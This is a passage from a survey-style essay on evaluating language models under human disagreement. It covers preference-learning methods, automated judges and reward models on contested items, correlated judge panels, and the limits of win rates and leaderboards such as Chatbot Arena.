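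They also expect their theorem to hold when each pair has its own error rate, with the average in place of ε. This seems too optimistic when the error rate depends on the topic. If one topic makes up 20% of the data, and all of its labels are flipped but no others are, the average error rate is only 20%, yet the model won't learn the right answers on that topic from any amount of data labeled this way.

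The last row of the table is the running example, in which four of the 20 choices favor Y, all from group B. A developer who takes these for uniform flips might train with rDPO and set ε to 20%. On prompts 3 and 4, where people split 60–40, rDPO's target would then be a 67% preference for X. With ε set to 40%, the target would be 100%. This shift recovers the true preferences in a flip test, but here it shrinks or erases a real minority.

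A method that works when labels are flipped uniformly at random may not work when people's preferences differ. In a flip test, the researchers know that the original labels are the target, so the best method is the one that ignores dissenting labels most completely. When dissenting labels reflect real disagreement, that method does the most harm to the people who disagree.

Annotator identities don't solve the problem by themselves, because RE-PO can misclassify group B as random voters, just as the Dawid–Skene model did. RE-PO fits the settings that make the recorded votes most probable. If group B is classified as random, group A's votes have a probability of 1, and group B's eight votes have a probability of 0.5⁸, or 0.0039. If everyone is classified as reliable and RE-PO fits the 60–40 splits, the probability is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or 0.0012. RE-PO therefore favors the wrong explanation, which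 makes the votes about three times more probable.

The higher AlpacaEval 2 score doesn't show whether this happened on MultiPref, because it averages an automated judge's verdicts, and none of MultiPref's annotators judged the new answers. Even in a survey of users, the average could hide harm to a minority. If satisfaction rose by 8 points among 80% of people and fell by 10 points among the other 20%, the average would rise by 4.4 points, the same as Llama-3-8B's gain.

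Researchers could test RE-PO better by asking the annotators it rated as unreliable to compare answers from the models trained with and without it. They could also adapt the flip test by replacing 20% of the annotators with simulated people who consistently prefer, say, shorter answers, instead of flipping labels at random. They could then score each trained model against each group's preferences separately.

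## Automated judges and reward models on contested items

Most benchmark scores for chatbots now come from automated judges or reward models, because asking annotators to compare every new model's answers is slow and expensive. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) write in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* that model rankings, reward model training and alignment work across the field now rely on automated judges. These judges work quickly. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three language models judge 2,500 pairs of answers twice each on a single workstation, and the slowest took about two hours.

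Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would name a clear winner when people agree and report a tie when their preferences are likely to diverge. A tie is better than a false winner, but it doesn't show whether people are indifferent or strongly divided. A judge could instead report the expected split, such as 60–40. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) takes this approach, calibrating automated judges to the distribution of human preferences.

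How a judge handles disagreement affects the reported win rate. In the running example, a judge that always picks the majority's favorite gives X a win rate of 100%. A judge that scores prompts 3 and 4 as ties, each worth half a win, gives X 75%. Only a judge that reports how people split on each prompt reproduces the human win rate of 80%.

This problem remains even after statistical correction for judges' mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts scores for the judge's error rates, but assumes that people agree or have already settled their differences. It acknowledges that subjective tasks may need a distribution of human judgments as the target.

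### Judges name winners anyway

Zhang and colleagues gave an automated judge pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. They recorded how often the judge named a winner:

| Human judgments of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
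| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge could report ties, and did so more often when most annotators saw no difference. On MultiPref, it picked a winner as often for diverging pairs as for high-agreement pairs. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs, but not for those that divided annotators most strongly.

The judge isn't always wrong to pick a winner, since a diverging pair may have a 3–1 majority. But it favored particular kinds of answer. On diverging MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused, compliance won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers refused, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while flat statements of inability won 22%. On a separate set of ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations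 averaged 8.48 out of 10, and requests for clarification averaged 6.94. A developer who prefers brief refusals or clarifying questions would therefore score lower for a policy that many users may like.

### Newer judges

These results come from 2024 models. Jha tested three newer open-weight judges, two from the Qwen3.6 family and one Gemma-4 model, on MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. When the majority labels of the two groups differed, the judges matched the crowdworkers 40 to 46% of the time, the experts 33 to 34%, and neither group the rest of the time. The overall lean toward crowdworkers was small, at 2 to 4 points in the main analysis, and for two of the three judges the margin of error included zero.

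The order of the answers mattered more. The three judges reversed their preference on 24 to 45% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Evaluators could count each reversal as a tie, but such a tie reflects the judge's sensitivity to position and may have nothing to do with disagreement among people.

The response format also affects how often a judge reports a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two formats on 7,000 pairs of answers. When the judge scored each answer separately, 59.8% of pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly. Direct comparison helped on pairs where the separate scores had hidden a real difference, picking the better answer 78.5% of the time. On a contested item, however, it would push the judge to name a single winner even though people disagree about which answer is better.

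Automated judges can show some caution when the answer options allow it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models questions about court opinions and let them answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. This is evidence that models can recognize difficult questions, but an answer of "hard to say" doesn't estimate how many people would take each side.

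Small gaps between a judge's scores can be informative too. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, compares a judge's scores with 2,990 decisive human preferences. The judge matched the human choice about half the time when its scores differed by less than two points, and 87.0% of the time when they differed by more than ten. The benchmark therefore treats gaps below two points as ties. This works well for figures of similar quality, but it doesn't show that the judge can detect when people have opposing tastes.

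The same study found that the judge matched an individual annotator 72.4% of the time, while two annotators matched each other only 59.1% of the time. A judge can produce this kind of gap just by always picking the majority answer. If 80% of people prefer the same one of two answers on every item, this judge will match a random person 80% of the time, while two random people will match each other only 68% of the time. High agreement with individual people is therefore a poor test of whether a judge can identify contested items.

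*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites a wider study in which language models generally struggled to predict human disagreement. The newer results are more encouraging for disagreement that comes from difficult questions than for disagreement that comes from opposed preferences.

### Reward models that predict a spread

A small gap between two reward scores could also indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In this test, the AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

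Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, no better than chance. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority label didn't help. A score below 0.5 means diverging pairs tended to have slightly larger gaps than the others, perhaps because people often disagree about obvious differences, such as length, that also strongly affect reward scores.

The researchers then trained a model that predicts two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance). It treats an annotator's score for the answer as a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and spread. For answers a and b, the difference between the two scores then has:

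mean = μ(a) − μ(b)

variance = σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b)

Here ρ is the correlation between an annotator's scores for the two answers. During training, the researchers set it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. The area under the normal curve in each range gives the predicted share of annotators who hold that opinion. Training adjusts the means and spreads until these shares come close to the actual votes.

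Suppose two answers have equal means and ρ is 0. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call a tie, while 24% will significantly prefer one answer and another 24% the other. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning in both cases.

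To rank pairs by divisiveness, the researchers calculated:

|μ(a) − μ(b)| − λ(σ(a) + σ(b))

A low value indicates likely disagreement, and the weight λ was chosen on separate data. The AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, still much closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect detection (1.0). The model did not lose accuracy in exchange: on MultiPref, it picked annotators' preferred answers 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best ordinary model.

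An earlier version of the method used only wins and losses and did worse, with an AUROC of 0.549 and an accuracy of 53.3% on MultiPref. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that win-loss data can't determine the size of the standard deviations, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted win probabilities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' fixed cutoffs for ties and significant preferences avoid this problem, because the same doubling would change the predicted number of ties.

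Fang and colleagues instead add two labels to each answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding the first and a 50% chance of exceeding the second. A normal distribution fits both figures only if its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. They report better reward models on four datasets with diverging preferences, including MultiPref. However, they generated the threshold labels with other reward models and automated judges, so the estimated spread may partly describe those models' scores instead of people's opinions.

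A normal distribution also has only one peak. In the running example, X's answer to prompt 3 received scores of 9, 9, 9, 3 and 3. A normal curve fitted to these scores would peak at their mean, 6.6, although nobody gave a score between 4 and 8. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows predictions with several peaks and reports that these predictions are more common on examples where human ratings disagree.

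Zhang and colleagues also trained a simpler classification model that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, so it can represent raters split into two camps. They measured an answer's divisiveness by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. This model had the best AUROC on HelpSteer2, 0.648, but was slightly less accurate than the mean-and-variance model.

### Should benchmarks drop contested prompts?

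The researchers used the classification model to look for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an automated judge. They calculated the divisiveness of answers from the five top-ranked language models, averaged the results for each prompt, and read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them (42%), some models complied and others refused. Another eight (16%) were ambiguous requests. The WildBench judge rated compliance above refusal whenever both occurred. In six of the ambiguous cases, a model asked for clarification, and in five of those the judge rated a competing answer higher.

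The check found a consistent bias toward compliance, but it doesn't show how people would have voted on these prompts. The researchers also didn't read 50 random prompts for comparison, so we can't tell how much the ranking helped. The classification model was trained on HelpSteer2, where disagreements over refusals are rare.

Zhang and colleagues propose that benchmarks of general ability should include only prompts on which people largely agree. Their strongest argument is that several policies can be reasonable on a contested prompt. For example, a developer may want a system to refuse whenever some users would consider compliance unsafe, and a judge that always rewards compliance makes that system look less capable.

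But removing contested prompts also removes the cases that distinguish methods designed for diverse users. Suppose a third method, Z, gives the same answers as X to prompts 1 and 2 in the running example but, on the other two prompts, adapts its answers to each person's taste. On prompts 1 and 2 alone, X and Z get identical scores, so a developer would have no reason to choose Z, although it serves group B much better.

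Contested items are also useful for testing judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) had to discard some items whose labels contradicted each other, and it prioritized keeping the most contested ones. This left 130 items, with annotators unanimous on 75.4% of them. Prioritizing the most clear-cut items would have left 106, with annotators unanimous on 90.6%. The paper argues that a set on which people nearly always agree can't distinguish a competent judge from a mediocre one.

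The automatic detectors aren't accurate enough to use for removing contested pairs. If the divisiveness scores of contested and uncontested pairs are normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.648 that wrongly removes 20% of the uncontested pairs will catch only about 38% of the contested ones. Such a detector is better used to find prompts that need more human judgments. The benchmark can then report results on the contested prompts separately from the general score.

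### Nine judges and two effective votes

Some evaluators combine several judges by majority vote, hoping that different models will make different mistakes. Unlike the members of a human panel, these judges are usually all meant to predict the same preferred answer. On prompt 3 of the running example, nine judges that predict majority opinion accurately would vote 9–0 for X, although 40% of people prefer Y. Even if the judges were perfectly independent, combining them would only make the panel more likely to pick the majority's choice.

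In practice, judges aren't independent either. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The average of n judges then has an error variance of (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). A panel of independent judges would need only this many members to do equally well:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with uncorrelated errors count as nine effective votes, but only as one if they always make the same errors. As the number of judges grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.4, adding judges can never produce more than 2.5 effective votes.

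*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main tests used three datasets from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels for each item. In MNLI and SNLI, people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the better explanation of a situation. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement. A judge was counted as wrong when it differed from the human majority. A fourth test used 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench.

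| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy of nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The prediction in the last column keeps each judge's pattern of errors at three levels of item difficulty but assumes that the judges vote independently within each level. Dividing difficulty into finer levels explained more of the shortfall, but most of it remained unexplained. Using models from different developers helped little, and the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94.

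Kohli simulated ten-person panels from the human labels, and these panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. He drew the labels independently for each item, so the figures don't reflect any tendency of particular people to agree across items. They still suggest that human votes contain more independent information than the judges' votes do.

If every departure from the majority counts as an error, all nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. Of these items, 36 came from the third with the most human disagreement. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these cases are better described as the panel siding with a minority.

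Kohli therefore also compared the whole distribution of panel votes with the human one, measuring the distance between them as the share of votes that would have to change to make them match. This distance averaged 0.19 on the items with the least human disagreement and 0.35 on those with the most. Part of the increase comes from having only nine votes. If people split 50–35–15, the votes of nine randomly chosen people would differ from that split by about 0.18 on average. The judges' 0.35 is nearly twice that, which Kohli attributes to a tendency to settle on one answer instead of reflecting the human spread.

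Other studies also found many shared errors, so judges that agree may all have missed the same problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that a majority vote of eight judges was less accurate on preferences about advertising in chatbot answers than one small judge trained on human preferences. Song and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 language models. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72. In one example, all three gave more than 9 out of 10 to a business plan for a Chinese tutoring company and missed that China had banned such businesses in 2021.

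### CARE and VoirDire

Kohli found that weighting judges by accuracy and Dawid–Skene estimation closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which sets the weights from the correlations between judges' errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that methods that model the hidden causes of shared errors face the same limit, but he didn't test any. The effective-votes formula applies to equally weighted judges, and unequal weights can sometimes do better. Suppose an answer has quality q and a length effect c, and one judge scores it q + c while another scores it q + 2c. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the formula counts them as one vote, but twice the first score minus the second is exactly q. The right weights are hard to find when nobody knows q or c.

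Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to find them from patterns in the judges' scores. For numerical scores, their method works as follows:

1. Calculate how strongly each pair of judges remains related after accounting for all the others.
2. Split these relationships into direct links between a few judges and hidden factors that affect many judges at once.
3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as biases, such as a taste for long answers.
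4. Weight the judges according to how closely their scores follow the quality factor.

A second version, for choices between answers, divides the judges into three roughly independent groups and uses patterns across all three to estimate the factors. Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. On UltraFeedback, CARE's average error was 0.623, 26.8% below majority vote but only 9% below a simple average of the scores. One of the two versions had the highest accuracy on five of the six classification and preference datasets, but which version did better varied by dataset.

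Step 3 is the weak point because if every judge scores long answers higher, length could be the strongest hidden factor, and CARE would label it quality. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves that in a simple model with two hidden factors, even unlimited scores aren't enough to identify which factor is quality. CARE can use a few human ratings to resolve this ambiguity.

VoirDire resolves it by rewriting some answers to be longer, shorter or differently formatted, while trying to preserve their content, and having the same judges score both versions. In the example above, a rewrite that raises c by 1 raises the first judge's score by 1 and the second's by 2, which reveals the weights that cancel the effect. With many judges, VoirDire first reduces the parts of their scores that respond most to rewriting. It then chooses weights that make the combined score vary as much as possible between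 items and as little as possible between versions of the same item.

On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, VoirDire was 64.6% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the better version of CARE and 51.7% for majority vote. It beat CARE on 11 of 12 datasets and lost narrowly on CivilComments, a dataset about toxic comments. VoirDire needs extra judge calls and some labeled data to choose its settings. A rewrite meant to change only an answer's style may also change its quality.

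CARE and VoirDire each return one consensus score or choice per item, and their tests compare it with one human score or label, so neither recovers human disagreement. VoirDire can even remove what people disagree about, because it treats length and formatting as distractions, while Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of diverging preferences. Researchers could adapt VoirDire by showing the original and rewritten answers to annotators as well as judges. If some annotators consistently preferred the longer version and others the shorter one, their tastes would really differ, and a single corrected score would be the wrong target.

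## What an average win rate measures and what it hides

Whether people or automated judges supply the verdicts, most benchmarks condense them into a single win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, the formula is:

win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / all comparisons

An average win rate estimates the chance that a random judge prefers the system's answer to a random opponent's on a random prompt, counting a tie as half a win. The evaluator chooses the judges, opponents and prompts, so the same system can have many different win rates.

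### What changes the number

In the running example, X wins 80% of the comparisons because every annotator prefers whichever answer they scored higher. Suppose instead that they call a tie whenever their two scores are only one point apart. All ten comparisons on prompts 1 and 2 become ties, which leaves X with six wins and four losses on the other two prompts. Its win rate then depends on the rule for ties:

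| Rule | X's win rate |
|---|---|
| A tie counts as half a win | 55% |
| Ties are left out | 60% |
| A tie counts as a failure to win | 30% |

Ties are common. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and pick one or call a tie. Ties made up 35% of the votes between unrelated models and 44% of those between two versions of the same model.

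The win rate also depends on the mix of prompts and the makeup of the panel. X wins every vote on the uncontested prompts and 60% on the contested ones, so its win rate would be 96% on a benchmark with 10% contested prompts and 64% on one with 90%. If three of the five annotators belonged to group B instead of two, X's win rate would fall from 80% to 70%.

Under majority voting, a larger panel can also raise a system's win rate without people liking its answers any more. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the system's answer on every prompt. Its win rate is 60% if each vote is counted separately. If the majority vote decides each prompt, the expected win rate is 68% with five annotators and about 98% with 101.

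Finally, a system's win rate is higher against weaker opponents, so raw win rates are comparable only between systems that faced the same opponents. Leaderboards with many systems usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

### Direction without strength

On prompt 4, X wins the vote 3–2, but Y has the higher mean score, 6.6 to 6.2. The three annotators who prefer X score it two points higher than Y, and the two who prefer Y score it four points higher than X. A vote records which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so the three weak preferences outweigh the two strong ones.

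X still has the higher mean on the whole benchmark because it also wins on the prompts where everyone agrees. But if 90% of the prompts were evenly divided between prompts like 3 and 4, and the rest were like 1 and 2, X would win 64% of the votes and have a lower mean than Y (6.56 versus 6.64).

The mean also has a weakness, because it treats one person's 2 as equal to another's. If annotators 4 and 5 use the low end of the scale more freely than the others, their four-point gaps may not reflect a stronger preference. A win rate avoids this problem because it ignores the strength of preferences.

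### How much satisfaction a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much the missing information can lower average satisfaction. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each user, and that each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model. The score gap in that model is *choice sharpness*, which the paper calls temperature, times the difference between the two answers' utilities. People with higher sharpness more reliably pick the answer they value more. At a sharpness of 4.6, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases. If the utilities differ by only 0.1, the user picks the answer they value more in 61% of cases.

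The *distortion* of an alignment method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best model. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(sharpness / 2) · (1 + exp(−sharpness)) / (1 − exp(−sharpness))

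For sharp choices, this is about half the sharpness. At a sharpness of 4.6 it is 2.34, so even with unlimited votes, the best possible guarantee is 43% of the highest achievable average utility.

The proof uses a population whose votes don't show that one answer is much better than the rest. Suppose the sharpness is 4.6 and 19% of users value answer *a* at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81% value *a* at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks *a* 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, so *a* gets almost exactly half of the votes against any rival. The other answers also split evenly with one another. Yet *a*'s average utility is 0.19, while each other answer's is 0.08. Because every comparison comes out even, no method can identify *a* except by luck.

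*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game between two language models instead of fitting scores. Each model is optimized to win more votes than the other without drifting too far from the starting model. At the solution, neither model can improve its win rate by changing its answers. The resulting model therefore wins at least half of the votes against every alternative within the drift limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that a model that wins half of the votes against an opponent has at least 43% of the opponent's average utility at a sharpness of 4.6.

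RLHF does worse, as does DPO, which is equivalent to it in this analysis. Without a limit on drift, RLHF's guarantee is always weaker than Nash learning's. For sharp choices, its distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning and at most the square of it. At a sharpness of 4.6, that upper bound is 5.5. With a limit on drift, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with sharpness.

A reward model can score a worse answer above a better one, as an example with three answers shows. Suppose 4% of users give answer b a utility of 1 and the other two answers 0. The other 96% give c a utility of 1, a 0.22 and b 0. At a sharpness of 4.6, b wins 4.9% of its votes against c, and a wins 4.6%. If nearly all comparisons include c, the reward model scores b above a, although a would beat b 70% of the time and has about five times its average utility. The mistake is harmless if the trained model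 can answer c. But if the starting model almost never produces c, the limit on drift leaves only a and b, and RLHF selects b.

This example requires annotators to compare answers very different from those the starting model usually gives. The exponential result doesn't apply when the answers come from the starting model itself, and Gölz and colleagues don't determine RLHF's exact guarantee in that case. They show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently.

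The results also assume that everyone has the same sharpness and that people's utilities are comparable, and they cover only one prompt at a time. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. Adding 1 to every utility in the 19% example would leave every vote unchanged, but the ratio between the best answer and the others would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. The worst case is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical RLHF model loses. The theory shows that a good win rate doesn't guarantee high average satisfaction, and that the choice of opponents can make the problem much worse.

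Gölz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with different tastes and tasks. The top-ranked model could have a much lower average utility than another ranked model. The ranking also depends on which pairs people compare, so they are particularly concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### When results do not fit on one scale

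A group can prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a even if each person's preferences are consistent, a result from social choice theory cited in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). Suppose a third of people rank three systems a, b, c, another third rank them b, c, a, and the rest rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with 67% of the votes. A benchmark that uses c as its fixed opponent gives b a win rate of 67% and a only 33%, although a beats b head to head.

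Full cycles between language models seem to be rare. In the Chatbot Arena data that *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined, GPT-4 beat every other selected model, which rules out a cycle at the top. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models on the prompts from AlpacaEval. For four selected trios of models, its preferences were non-transitive on 4 to 8% of the prompts, compared with 21 to 23% when the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. But when they showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair of answers in both orders and averaged its preferences over all prompts, they found no full cycles.

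The choice of opponent affected the ranking. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one in turn as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. Ordinary sampling error probably accounts for some of the changes, since closely matched models swap places easily. The researchers recommend a *round-robin tournament*, in which every model faces every other and a Bradley–Terry model combines the results. They also describe a version that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model mainly with others of similar strength.

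Human votes also don't fit a single scale exactly. In Bakshi and colleagues' data, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. When two versions of one model were compared directly, the higher-scoring version generally won more often than the scores predicted. Where the scores implied a 70% win rate, the typical result was 76%. One possible reason is that similar models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. The gap was smaller when ties counted as half a win.

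Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one. Comparing the two versions directly measures that better than the difference between their leaderboard scores.

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) also found cyclic patterns in Chatbot Arena votes that were too large to be sampling noise, and proposed limited attention as an explanation. An even vote may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that most voters missed. If attention varies between pairs, a Bradley–Terry model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention should make similar models harder to tell apart, whereas voters separate them more sharply.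 Limited attention may still explain other departures from the Bradley–Terry model.

### Long answers

Automated judges tend to prefer longer answers, so developers can raise a win rate by making a model wordier. To adjust for this, Dubois and colleagues introduced AlpacaEval's *length-controlled win rate* in 2024. It uses a regression to predict the judge's choice from factors that include the difference in length between the answers, then recalculates the win rate with that difference set to zero.

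Suppose a system wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.50 of the log-odds to longer answers, the remainder is −0.09, and the length-controlled win rate for the same answers is 48%.

Xu and colleagues compared rankings of their 20 models with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The models form 190 pairs, and the reported correlations imply that this many were in a different order:

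| Method | Without length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin tournament | 30 | 13 |

Length control improved agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking much more than the tournament did. However, the version of that ranking used in the test had also been adjusted for length and formatting, so part of the improvement comes from making the same adjustment to both rankings. The test doesn't show that length-controlled scores are closer to what people choose when they see the full answers.

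Length can also be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer, and a single correction can't represent both people who like detail and people who like brevity. If half the judges favor long answers and the other half favor short ones just as strongly, the average effect of length is zero, and the correction changes nothing. Evaluators should therefore publish both the raw and length-controlled win rates, along with the average length of each system's answers.

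### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and find the pair of models with the smallest gap across the boundary of interest, such as first and second place.
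2. Estimate how much the gap would change if each vote were missing.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the model again without them and check whether the order has changed.

If the order hasn't changed, the method moves on to the next closest pair. Step 4 makes every reported change certain, but the approximation in step 2 can miss a smaller set that would also work.

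The table shows the results for human votes. Vision Arena, Webdev Arena and Search Arena are related websites for image questions, web design and search. The last column uses a ranking that allows for sampling error by placing one model below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Platform | Total votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
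| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A Bradley–Terry model gives upsets a lot of weight. If it gives a system a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls the system's score down 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up.

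That removing two votes could change the top model mainly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was likewise enough to change the top team. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it used expert annotators and carefully written questions. It also had only six models, and wider gaps between them would also make the ranking more robust. Rankings from automated judges were not clearly more or less robust than those from people.

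Removing the most influential votes is also very different from ordinary sampling error. Removing a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, about 575, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. On every other platform, the top model stayed on top in all 100 trials.

More data reduces sampling error, but removing a small share of the votes may still reverse the result. Suppose a system wins 51% of its votes against one opponent. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. With a million votes, it is 0.05 points, and the lead is almost certainly real. In both cases, removing wins equal to just over 2% of all votes would reverse the result. A confidence interval shows whether another sample of voters would probably produce the same leader, while the removal test shows whether the lead depends on a few votes, which the evaluator can then read and check.

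### Publishing only the best score

A leaderboard can also mislead when developers choose which scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena data from January 2024 to April 2025. They report that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best one and withdraw the rest. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

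Choosing the highest score selects for luck as well as quality. To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. The difference could easily be due to chance, but four other models ranked between the two copies. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

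Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is a genuine improvement. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. The size of the total advantage is uncertain, because their paper puts the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

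Private testing also gives developers more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training. In one experiment, the researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main recommendation is to publish every score, including those from private tests. A developer could also choose the best version privately and then collect new votes for the published score. That would remove the advantage that comes from luck, but not the benefit of extra training data.

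### When a win rate is enough

Despite these problems, win rates are useful. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer without learning a rating scale, and a result such as "users preferred the new version 60% of the time" is easy to understand. Huang and colleagues note that public voting is easy to scale, needs no expert annotators and covers many kinds of users and prompts.

A win rate can be sufficient when people have similar preferences and every system answers the same prompts against the same opponent. Disagreement between annotators is then mostly noise, and the system with the higher win rate is usually better. A win rate is also more informative when wins and losses are similar in size. A system that gives slightly better answers than its opponent to 90% of prompts and dangerous answers to the rest can have a 90% win rate, even if everyone agrees about every answer.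 Measuring that risk requires a tail measure such as CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes.

### What to publish with a win rate

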